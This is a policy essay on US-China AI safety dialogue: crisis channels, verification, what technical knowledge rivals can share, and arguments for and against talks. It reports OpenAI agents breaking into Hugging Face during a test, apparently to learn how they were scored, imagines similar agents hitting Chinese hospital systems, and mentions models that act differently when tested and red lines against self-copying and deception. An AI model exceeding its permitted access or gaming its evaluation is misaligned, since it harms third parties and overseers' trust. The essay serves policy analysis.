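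Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude attribution (arguments about who is responsible) so that it doesn't fill up with accusations. However, the receiver's most urgent question in the first hours is whether the other government ordered the attack, and a message that avoids the question may look evasive. In Jiang's version, the sender answers it directly. The two ideas are compatible if a government may use the channel to say "we did not order this" but not to accuse the other side.

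The receiver must also know that a message really came from the other government. AI can now imitate a voice or face so well that a phone call is weak proof of who is speaking, and a criminal or a third country might send a false alert. Digital signatures solve most of this problem. The sender's computer uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word on the way, the check fails. The governments would have to exchange the public keys in person beforehand and run the channel on equipment that an AI attack on ordinary networks could not disable. Even an alert with a valid signature could be false, since the signature only proves who sent it.

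### Who answers, and how fast

The September texts do not require a reply, and Elmgren and Koh want the channel to remain voluntary. If Freeman is right that Chinese leaders may need days to settle on a full answer, a duty to give one would fail. But the governments could agree that a duty officer will confirm within 15 minutes that a message has arrived. An officer needs no political instructions to write "received", and the sender would know that any silence afterwards meant the other side was deliberating. Regular test messages would also help, because a missed test would reveal a problem before anyone depends on the line.

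Elmgren and Koh would put the State Department in charge on the American side, with CAISI as its technical partner. The State Department already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, and CAISI already has contacts at the main developers. On the Chinese side, they propose the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. The Cyberspace Administration might lead because it has more technical knowledge and is closer to the leadership.

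Asia Society says Chinese officials may not welcome CAISI as a diplomatic counterpart, because the centre also assesses Chinese companies' models and its findings are sometimes politically charged. Neither proposal gives the Treasury a role in running the line, although Bessent negotiated it.

Jiang would use a military line instead, because automated cyber defences can escalate faster than people can intervene. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious traffic, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. This is a serious argument for involving the armed forces, but when disputes arise, military contacts have tended to be the first that China cuts off. Godek and Elmgren want technical subgroups for both civilian and military matters, and would adapt existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world, such as drones. That seems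 safer, as long as the officers and civilians know which of them should call about a cyberattack.

Companies also need to be part of the system. Lim and Kok point out that the American alert proposal did not involve the private sector. A State Department official who receives a question from China in the middle of the night can answer it only if someone at the developer can be reached.

### Follow-up and confidentiality

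A single alert is usually incomplete because the sender is still finding out what happened. Godek and Elmgren therefore include a review after each incident, similar to the yearly meetings of the American and Soviet navies. The review could establish whether the alert was correct and whether the threshold needs to change. A separate routine exchange could cover less urgent lessons. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at a workshop of the American standards agency, also distinguishes continuous sharing of knowledge from formal notice of a particular incident.

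The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials start before the September talks by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face break-in and taking questions. Much of the story was already public, so a briefing would have disclosed little, and both sides could have practised talking about an accident that had not harmed China. Neither government has said whether such a briefing took place.

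Keeping alerts confidential and making them public both have drawbacks. If officials expect the other side to publish their alerts, they will send fewer and have lawyers help write them. Bessent has described private AI talks to reporters within hours, so Beijing has some reason to expect this. American developers have their own worries, since state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Center for American Progress. A company that fears a lawsuit will tell Washington less, leaving it with less to share with Beijing.

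If the United States and China keep every alert secret, other countries may go on using a system that both governments know is unsafe. The two governments could agree not to publish each other's messages without consent, while each remains free to warn people in danger about the flaw itself.

### The Hugging Face break-in, with a Chinese victim

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in a cybersecurity test, though nobody had told them to attack the site. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Because Hugging Face is based in the United States, the incident mostly raised questions for engineers, lawyers and the police.

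Suppose the agents had entered the network that handles health insurance for a Chinese province, and at eight in the morning hospitals became unable to process payments. In Washington it would be eight the previous evening.

Beijing would learn of the attack quickly, because Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious breach. By mid-morning, its security agencies might know that hundreds of coordinated intruders were working from rented American computers and showing a level of skill that few organisations have. They would not know whether a company, a gang or the NSA had sent them. Since Chinese officials already feared that the United States could use Mythos against China, many would suspect the NSA and ask whether the attack on hospitals was a test before an attack on power stations.

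The US government would know nothing at this point. OpenAI's staff might notice strange activity during the night, stop the test and call the company's lawyers before calling the government. Chinese officials might think the attack ended suddenly because a professional attacker had got what he wanted.

Without a channel, a Chinese spokesperson might accuse the United States by evening in Beijing, when most American officials would be arriving at work. The White House, hearing of the attack from the news, would probably deny the accusation. The denial would be honest but partly wrong, since an American company was responsible. When OpenAI's account reached the White House a few hours later, officials would have to correct themselves in public. Few people in Beijing would believe the correction, and Chinese agencies might by then have started looking for an American network to break into in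 retaliation.

With a working channel, a duty officer in Beijing could send the list of addresses by ten in the morning and ask whether the operation was American and still going on. The officer in Washington would confirm receipt, find out which cloud company owned the computers, and reach OpenAI before midnight. The officer might then send a second message explaining that the operation was a private company's test, that the government had not ordered it, that it had stopped at 11.40 Beijing time, and that a full report would follow. Beijing could at least check the time against its own records, and would have a reason to wait until the next day before accusing anybody.

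Even with the channel, some Chinese officials would still think that the test was a cover story, and the hospitals would still have lost a day's payments. Washington would have admitted that an American company had lost control of agents able to break into a government network, revealing to a rival both a new ability and a weakness. Beijing would have shown how quickly it detects intruders and what it can see.

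Both governments might be tempted to stay silent for these reasons, but Beijing would probably gain more from asking Washington about incidents. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese leadership worries less about its own laboratories than about an American one rushing out a dangerous model. The incident channel is so far the only arrangement through which Washington might tell Beijing about such a model early.

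### Could a government use the channel to lie?

A government could attack a rival's network and then report the attack as an AI accident. It could make that excuse without a channel, but a channel would let it do so before the victim had decided how to respond, which might gain it some hours. It could also use the channel to send false alerts that make the rival disconnect a healthy system, or to ask questions only to learn what the rival's defences had detected.

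Checks after an incident limit how often a country can pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. A company whose AI agents really did escape should have logs, billing records and staff who remember the incident. Anyone faking an escape would have to invent all of this, and Chinese investigators could compare it with what they found on the victim's machines. Repeated incidents that hit military or commercial targets would also soon look deliberate. However, the United States might refuse to hand over such records for fear of exposing trade secrets, and Beijing could reasonably treat a refusal as suspicious.

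An alert is also more believable if it arrives before Chinese engineers have found the intrusion. The engineers can check it the same day, and by sending it American officials would have given up access that an attacker would want to keep. Once the victim has found the intruder, both an honest government and a dishonest one have reason to call the attack an accident, so the message is almost no evidence that it was one.

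## Which risks can rivals discuss without helping each other compete?

An alert reaches the other government only after something has gone wrong. In the AI dialogue, officials could compare beforehand how they test models and prevent accidents. But knowledge that makes a model safer can also make it more capable or reveal its weaknesses to an opponent.

Training with human feedback is a simple example. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. The model becomes less likely to help with a crime, but also better at doing what its user wants. An American engineer who explained the latest version of this technique in Beijing would make Chinese models both safer and more useful, including for hacking. Guest and Williams (2024) add in *Topics for track IIs*, an IAPS paper, that even research into what happens inside a model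 seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

They also worry about what experts might reveal about their country's abilities. For example, an expert who mentions that the AI controlling a power grid fails in unusual conditions has identified a target for attack. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a government that overestimates its rival may race harder. Guest and Williams report that formal models of AI races differ on which danger is greater. In one model, more information about rivals makes the race riskier, but in a later one this happens only if a small lead greatly raises the chance of finishing first.

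Rivals have safely shared technical information before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets, and that both countries gained from preventing an accident.

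### What the two countries' documents have in common

One way to find subjects for talks is to look for worries that both countries have already written down. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read these in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of rule each discussed. Two of the researchers then graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

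They found strong overlap between the two countries on the risks of unreliable systems and of users not knowing how a system works. Overlap was moderate on bias, poor cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities such as helping to make weapons, and weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less about remedies. Both favoured consulting outside groups and using AI to improve safety, but they had little in common on legal liability or on limits to data and computing power.

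The strongest agreement was therefore about ordinary product safety, which is easy to discuss but far from the dangers that brought Bessent to the talks. On those dangers, the two sides sometimes used similar words for different tests. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could find on the internet. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to answer and still fail the American one if a user could get around the refusal.

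The study is now partly out of date. Its American evidence came largely from the Biden order, which Trump has rescinded. Agreement about extreme risks has probably grown on the Chinese side. Asia Society notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. Shanghai AI Lab has built tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said their results resembled his company's, according to Singer.

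Siddiqui and colleagues note that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. It also does not show where they would be safe. Two governments could agree that AI-assisted hacking is dangerous and still be unable to exchange information about it.

### Four ways that cooperation can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues asked whether joint research in each of four areas could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

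| Area of joint work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
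| Methods for evaluating models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Rivals can discuss protocols with the least risk of helping each other compete, because protocols mostly record what both sides already know. This also limits what anyone can learn from them, although a common form or definition can still be valuable. Countries sometimes use technical standards to favour their own companies, so this work also involves some rivalry.

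These ratings are reasoned judgments, not measurements. The 22 authors did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation, and none listed a Chinese affiliation. A Chinese security official might consider verification much riskier than "minimal to moderate", because the country with fewer advanced chips has more to hide about how it gets and uses them.

### What to share and what to withhold

The same test applies to the subjects most often suggested for the official talks. The examples below are only illustrations, but they show that almost every subject has parts that are safe to discuss and parts that are not.

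| Subject | Could share | Should withhold | Risk of helping a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | That an agent left its test environment, what it entered and how its operators stopped it | Working attack code and flaws that nobody has fixed | Low |
| Evaluation methods | How to check that a model did not see the test questions in training | Prompts that bring out its best hacking performance | Low for general methods, high for dangerous skills |
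| Biological misuse | How companies screen orders for synthetic DNA | Test questions that reveal steps towards a weapon | Low to moderate |
| Cyber misuse | Fixes for open-source software used in both countries | Lists of networks that a model can break into | High, except for published fixes |
| Protection of model weights | A standard for limiting who can copy the files | One company's actual defences and their gaps | Low for standards, high for details |
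| Verification | A published method for proving how much computing a training run used | Chip designs and the security layout of a data centre | Low to moderate |
| Keeping models to their instructions | Ways to detect that a model is behaving abnormally | Training recipes that also improve performance | Moderate |

Incident reports are useful even without much technical detail. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that anyone setting up a sharing scheme decide in advance what it will cover, such as incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and what it will exclude. It also recommends putting speed ahead of completeness. In October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested an even more cautious start, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Under what he called "selective sharing", the two governments could begin by discussing incidents that are already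 public.

But governments can share incident reports only if they collect them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November report written mainly by Chinese researchers, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report proposes closer international cooperation on incidents, testing and verification but does not examine military AI. Its writers say that it represents no country's position, so it is better evidence of what Chinese experts consider reasonable than of what the Chinese government would accept.

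With evaluation, it is harder to separate what is safe to share from what would help a rival compete. To learn how dangerous a model is, testers must get the best performance out of it, and the techniques they discover can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that adding the instruction to "think step by step" made models much better at many tasks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, developers then built the instruction into some of their products. A precise test of hacking skill can also help developers make a model better at hacking, because they can use the scores to see which changes work.

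Singer thinks the two countries could discuss how to organise a test, but not what goes into it. They could compare ways to set up red teams, which are groups that try to make a model misbehave. They should not explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. At the October event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that another fairly safe subject is how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Developers in both countries need a way to do this, and a method for exposing the behaviour does little to make a model more powerful.

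The American and Chinese governments have a clearer shared interest in preventing biological misuse of AI than cyber misuse. Neither gains if a terrorist group makes a virus. But both have hackers of their own, so a test showing that a model can break into a certain kind of router helps the attacker as well as warning the defender. Asia Society therefore thinks weapons-related misuse may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, and calls cyber operations particularly sensitive. The American Energy Department has helped develop software that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, and American developers are sharing the method through an industry body. Giving it to Beijing would be a bigger step, since anyone who studies what the software blocks might learn which knowledge matters most.

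Both countries' documents also express concern about the theft of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint standards for protecting weights, and ways for an outsider to confirm that a company's defences are good without seeing the weights. These would help against criminals, but American companies also fear Chinese spies, and Chinese companies presumably fear American ones, so neither will want to reveal much about their defences.

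The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 is one precedent for verification. It let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, carrying only certified sensors whose agreed resolution limited what the visitors could see. A device in a data centre might likewise report the total computing power used and nothing about the model, though the technology is still immature. One side could build in a hidden way to fake the result, so Bucknall and colleagues propose publishing the design and paying people who find flaws.

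*The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further and suggests that governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Each could then judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophic. Guest and Williams think a government may want to protect this kind of information, and a list of data centres would also help anyone planning to attack them. Sharing this information makes sense as preparation for limits on AI development, which neither government has agreed to discuss.

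Research on keeping models to their instructions raises the problem of human feedback again. Guest and Williams would concentrate on methods that do little to improve performance, such as detecting hazardous behaviour or preventing a system from seeking too much influence. Experts from both countries already discuss this field. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The agenda describes research on managing AI's risks as in many cases "an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

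This support for Bucknall's conclusions is less independent than it seems. The Singapore agenda cites Bucknall's paper for the claim, and Bucknall and Mindermann worked on both. Siddiqui was a lead author of both 2025 studies, and Singer helped write one of them. A fairly small group of specialists has developed this way of sorting subjects, and officials responsible for intelligence or weapons may sort them differently.

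### What should the official talks cover?

Several proposals in 2026 suggested agendas based on this thinking. Brookings and Kimmel would leave export controls out of the safety talks, and Singer would not trade them for safety promises. The proposals differ mainly over how ambitious the talks should be and who should take part.

Brookings has the most modest plan. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to exchange research and good practice on a short list of risks. Neither side would have to give anything up in return, and the talks would not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms". The plan would also exclude Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to abandon open-source models, though experts could discuss how to make such models more secure.

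Brookings argues against two other analysts who wanted the governments to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would somewhat constrain Chinese AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. Paul Triolo wanted the governments to define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled hacking and military escalation. At the October event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also rejected arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

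Brookings makes the better case for the first few meetings, since its approach wouldn't require either country to check on the other. But that approach can't handle measures that are worthwhile only if both countries adopt them, such as delaying a powerful model. McGuire's approach tries to solve that harder problem, but it would require both governments to want limits, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails.

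The rule on open-source models would be difficult to apply, because talks about criminals and terrorists will soon turn to such models. Casper and colleagues offer a way to discuss them without asking China to stop publishing. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the hardest safeguard for others to remove after release. Chinese and American researchers could compare how well filtering works. They should keep their lists of the most dangerous material to themselves, for the same reason they should withhold biological test questions.

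Asia Society focuses less on which subjects are discussed than on whether anyone could act on the results. Because neither government has a single agency with both the knowledge and the authority to do so, it expects several layers of talks to develop over at least one or two years. Expert bodies would compare evaluations, senior security officials and diplomats would oversee them, and the two sides would try out small confidence-building measures. Asia Society would begin with cyber and biological misuse, even though it warns that cyber is a sensitive subject. It would add loss of control later, and only if the talks went very well.

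For an essay in ChinaTalk before the September summit, Kimmel asked people with experience of talks with China to rate such ideas. Seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety scored twelve subjects from 1 to 5 on how much they mattered and how likely official talks were to make progress. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about almost every subject.

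When Kimmel combined the two scores, the highest-ranked topics were chemical, biological and nuclear misuse; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The sample was not representative, since its thirteen people came largely from one former diplomat's contacts and the official group included no Chinese participants. Still, the gap between the groups is believable, because former officials have seen Beijing cancel talks over Taiwan, while scholars mostly meet Chinese colleagues who want to keep talking.

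The proposals also differ on whom the US government should consult. Singer wants it to work closely with AI developers, who can tell when a question would expose a secret, although he acknowledges that they have their own interests. Kimmel wants it to request public comments, as it did for the new Board of Trade, so that scholars and small companies that officials seldom meet could contribute. Chinese officials could also read the published comments, so companies would probably keep the most useful details for private meetings.

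Chinese scholars tend to propose a wider agenda. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recommends communication about major incidents and joint discussion of safety testing, much like the Americans. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would add jobs, ethics, climate forecasting and farming. He would also ask Britain, France and Russia to accept the Lima principle on nuclear weapons, and consider extending it to other strategic weapons. Climate and farming are safe subjects because neither side has much to hide, but they could take up a whole day's meeting and leave no time to discuss dangerous models.

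Another Chinese proposal, published by China-US Focus, would separate the safety of the technology from the safety of its uses and work through case studies. Unofficial groups could meet first, with the governments' permission, to settle what each side expects. Such meetings might have exposed the mismatch in expectations before the Geneva talks.

### What the unofficial dialogues have tried

Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. The best documented, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, began in October 2019 and had gone through 14 rounds by June 2026. Brookings (2025) describes stable teams of experts who met in other countries, and online during the pandemic, to find where they agreed about the limits of AI in national security.

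The two teams soon discovered that they used the same words to mean different things. Each team wrote its own definitions instead of arguing over a single one, and Brookings published the first set in its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (August 2024). The work was slow. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and both defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They added one more in January 2026.

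Defining terms is worthwhile because some differences in meaning are easy to miss. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel points out that such words may refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. If each side wrote its own definition, negotiators could see which meaning each intends, and neither side would have to reveal secrets.

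The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more ambitious, bringing together scientists rather than security experts and aiming to produce public statements about extreme risks. At their first meeting, near Oxford in 2023, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others called for red lines in AI development in Beijing in March 2024. These would rule out systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, or deceive their creators.

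The group turned to enforcement when it met in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks governments to prepare for emergencies, require assurances of safety and support independent research on verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. This would protect secrets fairly well, because an American company would show its evidence to the US government and not to China's.

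These dialogues have shown that experts from both countries can agree on careful wording about very serious dangers. They are a weaker test of whether rivals can safely exchange technical knowledge. The participants mostly discussed definitions and principles, chose to attend because they cared about the subject, and did not have to carry out what they signed.

Unofficial groups can also discuss subjects that most of the American proposals would exclude from official safety talks. In October 2025, former officials, scholars and business people discussed semiconductors in Beijing and still issued an agreed text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

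### Did any of this reach official texts?

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an official agreement influenced by dialogue between scholars. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on human control of nuclear decisions among the results of its dialogue with Tsinghua. The dialogue had run for five years by then, so the claim dates from around the time of the Lima statement, and it is unclear which came first. The United States had also adopted the principle on its own in 2022. The scholars may have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with it, but there is no public evidence that they supplied the wording.

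The incident channel has a similar history. Xi and his foreign minister seemed to favour an emergency line in November 2023, before the Venice participants called for incident reporting and contingency plans in 2024. Xiao recommended communication about major incidents three months before the governments agreed to it. Scholars probably helped to keep the idea under discussion while the governments were not talking.

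Bessent hoped to exchange methods for testing models, as Singer and Brookings had recommended in May and July, but neither September text includes this. The red lines have had even less success. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control", at a British summit in 2023, but they have not jointly prohibited any of the systems that the scientists listed in Beijing.

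The glossary is the clearest example of officials neglecting the scholars' work. The scholars had spent years comparing definitions, but the two governments then used different names for their new dialogue and defined neither "AI" nor "SI".

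## Do the talks make either country safer?

By early December 2026, nobody could point to an AI accident that the talks had prevented or a secret that had been lost through them. Supporters and sceptics were therefore mostly making predictions, which depended a good deal on their existing views of the other country. A week before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each side saw the other as the problem.

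### The case for talking

Former American officials who support dialogue tend to argue that the talks serve American interests. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue on AI a matter of "self-preservation" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She told an Asia Society audience in July that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She said a country that stayed away would be unable to understand where its rival is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it".

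If Chu is right, Washington benefits from the talks. But she has also described what Beijing fears, so a Chinese official who reads her remarks has good reason to send delegates who will reveal very little.

Both sides can more easily agree on preventing misreadings, because neither gains from retaliating by mistake. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that people understand AI's benefits better than its possible harms, which can make them more afraid. He thought it was "a good thing" for the two countries simply to be talking. That is a little too generous, since each government published a complaint about the other at the end of the Geneva talks.

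Other supporters worry more about the AI race as a whole than about a single misunderstanding. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff".

### The case against

Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner". Before the September summit, Andrew Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, advised American officials to doubt that "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails" would do much to constrain China. He wanted them to judge the summit by what China did afterwards, not by the number of new agreements.

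His main evidence comes from the trade promises China made in May. By July the sale of Boeing aircraft was reportedly falling apart, and soybean purchases picked up only shortly before the next summit. In June, *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) had called it "ironic" for China to urge both sides to "honor our words" while it engaged in industrial espionage and stole intellectual property.

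Trade promises are a weak guide to promises about AI. China reportedly hesitated over Boeing aircraft because it feared depending on support that Washington could later restrict, so its hesitation is not a sign of bad faith. The 2015 understanding on hacking is a better precedent for the sceptics. It covered secret conduct in computer networks, and three years later an American official said China was violating it.

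Sceptics also fear that Beijing will use the talks to gain time. Harding cites analysts who think the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare before China's AI industry is no longer short of computing power. If they are right, China would benefit from a long, friendly dialogue during which Washington held back from new controls.

Harding objects to the concessions Washington might make in exchange for meetings, such as access to better chips or delayed arms sales to Taiwan, but he does not tell officials to refuse the meetings. Several supporters of the talks would also keep chips out of any bargain, so the two camps disagree less on this point than they seem to.

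### Why the administration thinks it can talk safely

Bessent's position combines parts of both arguments. He says the United States can discuss guardrails with China because it leads, and that it must keep leading. While his officials talked, White House spokesperson Kush Desai defended the administration's record on controls, saying it had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

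A lead in AI gives American negotiators more to bargain with, but also more to lose in any exchange of technical knowledge, because the country that is behind has more to learn. And if talks are safe only while America leads, Beijing has reason to expect that Washington will drop them once China catches up, so China might do better to put off any serious agreement until then.

According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become unless they share some guardrails. Bessent would probably reply that the United States would be even less secure without a lead. A country with a lead of several months has time to test a dangerous model before its rivals have one, but this helps only if it uses the time for testing instead of extending its lead.

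In a Pew survey reported in July, more than a third of Americans thought China, rather than the United States, led the world in AI (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*).

### The people who want to slow down

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to build, through international coordination, the capacity to slow automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of developing their successors. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for periods of very rapid progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. This would give both governments the tools for a slowdown if they later wanted one, without committing either to it now.

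Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But he also warned that not building AI at all "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He therefore wants to slow down without letting China take over.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into a plan, mostly for American companies, in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments and outside testing and give the government power to block risky training. Under the plan, a developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks.

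China does not have to agree to any of that, because a wait of two or three months is shorter than most estimates of the American lead. But Amodei supports a full pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He asks more of diplomacy than Bessent does, and his condition on verification is much like Harding's.

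Some critics doubt that Amodei is the right person to propose this. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accused Amodei of promoting an AI cold war and noted that he had told CBS News he held "a hawkish position on China". Self-interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but Beijing, which had already attacked Anthropic by name, is unlikely to trust a plan for mutual restraint from a company that wants tighter controls on China's chips.

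*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, goes furthest. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's AI. It uses "superintelligence" in the usual technical sense, not the White House's. The two governments have agreed to far less, since their dialogue so far commits them only to exchange views.

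### What Chinese experts want from the talks

Some Chinese experts asked for talks months before Mythos alarmed Washington. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their official dialogue on AI. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. AI Safety in China, which collected these views, describes China's policy community as open to dialogue.

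Scholars differ over how much the talks should attempt and over American motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua says the idea of an "AI race" distorts incentives and increases mistrust. She considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects on which both countries clearly share a risk. Her colleague Sun Chenghao hopes officials can keep disputes over chips from disrupting cooperation on cyberattacks, biological risks and uncontrolled AI agents.

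Cai is more suspicious of Washington. She wants each side to share as much as it receives, for example incident reports and testing methods. She also warns that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers. She is less worried that Washington will attack China than that it will use safety to decide what China may build.

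Opinions also differ on which countries should take part. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, argued in May that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards effective rules. Cai objects to a "closed club" of a few powers and wants developing countries to take part. After the September summit, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry similarly said that the UN should have a central role, according to Anadolu Agency.

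None of these experts opposes the dialogue, but that is weaker evidence of Chinese opinion than it seems. Scholars in China seldom publish attacks on policies Xi has endorsed, and those who write about AI safety for foreign readers are probably among the most supportive of cooperation. Chinese officials who think the talks are an American trap would have less reason to say so publicly.

### Do China's leaders share the worry?

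If Beijing doesn't fear advanced AI, it has little reason to keep a promise about it. Official statements suggest some fear. Xi told Trump in both Washington and Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control, and the *People's Daily* has called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent". But such statements are easy to make. Domestic rules are better evidence because they burden China's own companies.

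China regulates AI more strictly than the United States in some respects. For example, companies need approval before they offer chatbots to the public. But that approval is largely about forbidden content rather than the dangers of frontier models. The rules show that China's leadership is willing to hold back AI companies to keep political control, but not that it fears losing control of a model.

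Chinese developers' practices are also mixed. Shanghai AI Lab tests models for extreme risks, but several leading Chinese companies still publish the weights of their strongest models. If the Chinese government were very worried about terrorists misusing these models, it would probably have stopped these releases by now. It may be weighing the danger against the benefits to Chinese industry, as the US government does with its own companies.

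Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful tool rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Leaders who don't expect AGI may see little need for talks about losing control of it. But they are also not in the race to AGI that many Americans say the United States must win, which weakens the main American objection to slowing down. Chinese companies may have different goals, since DeepSeek's founder has said his company is trying to build AGI.

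There is fairly good evidence that Beijing worries about criminals, unreliable systems and American cyberattacks, but weaker evidence that it worries about models acting on their own. Americans usually ask only whether China's concerns are sincere, but a Chinese sceptic could make much the same case against trusting Washington, given Trump's own doubts about the danger.

### Have the talks given anything away?

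Blumenthal fears that a dialogue would involve the theft of intellectual property. That could happen in later rounds if experts begin to compare how they test models, but the talks so far appear to have been too general for it. Even without talks, Chinese companies that want to copy an American model can buy access through a reseller, and smugglers have carried advanced chips into China through third countries.

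Both governments can also take precautions. According to Harding, the United States told its whole delegation during the May summit to throw away anything they had received or bought in China. He thinks the US government probably feared espionage. He rightly takes this as a sign of deep mistrust, but it also shows that officials can meet a rival without trusting it.

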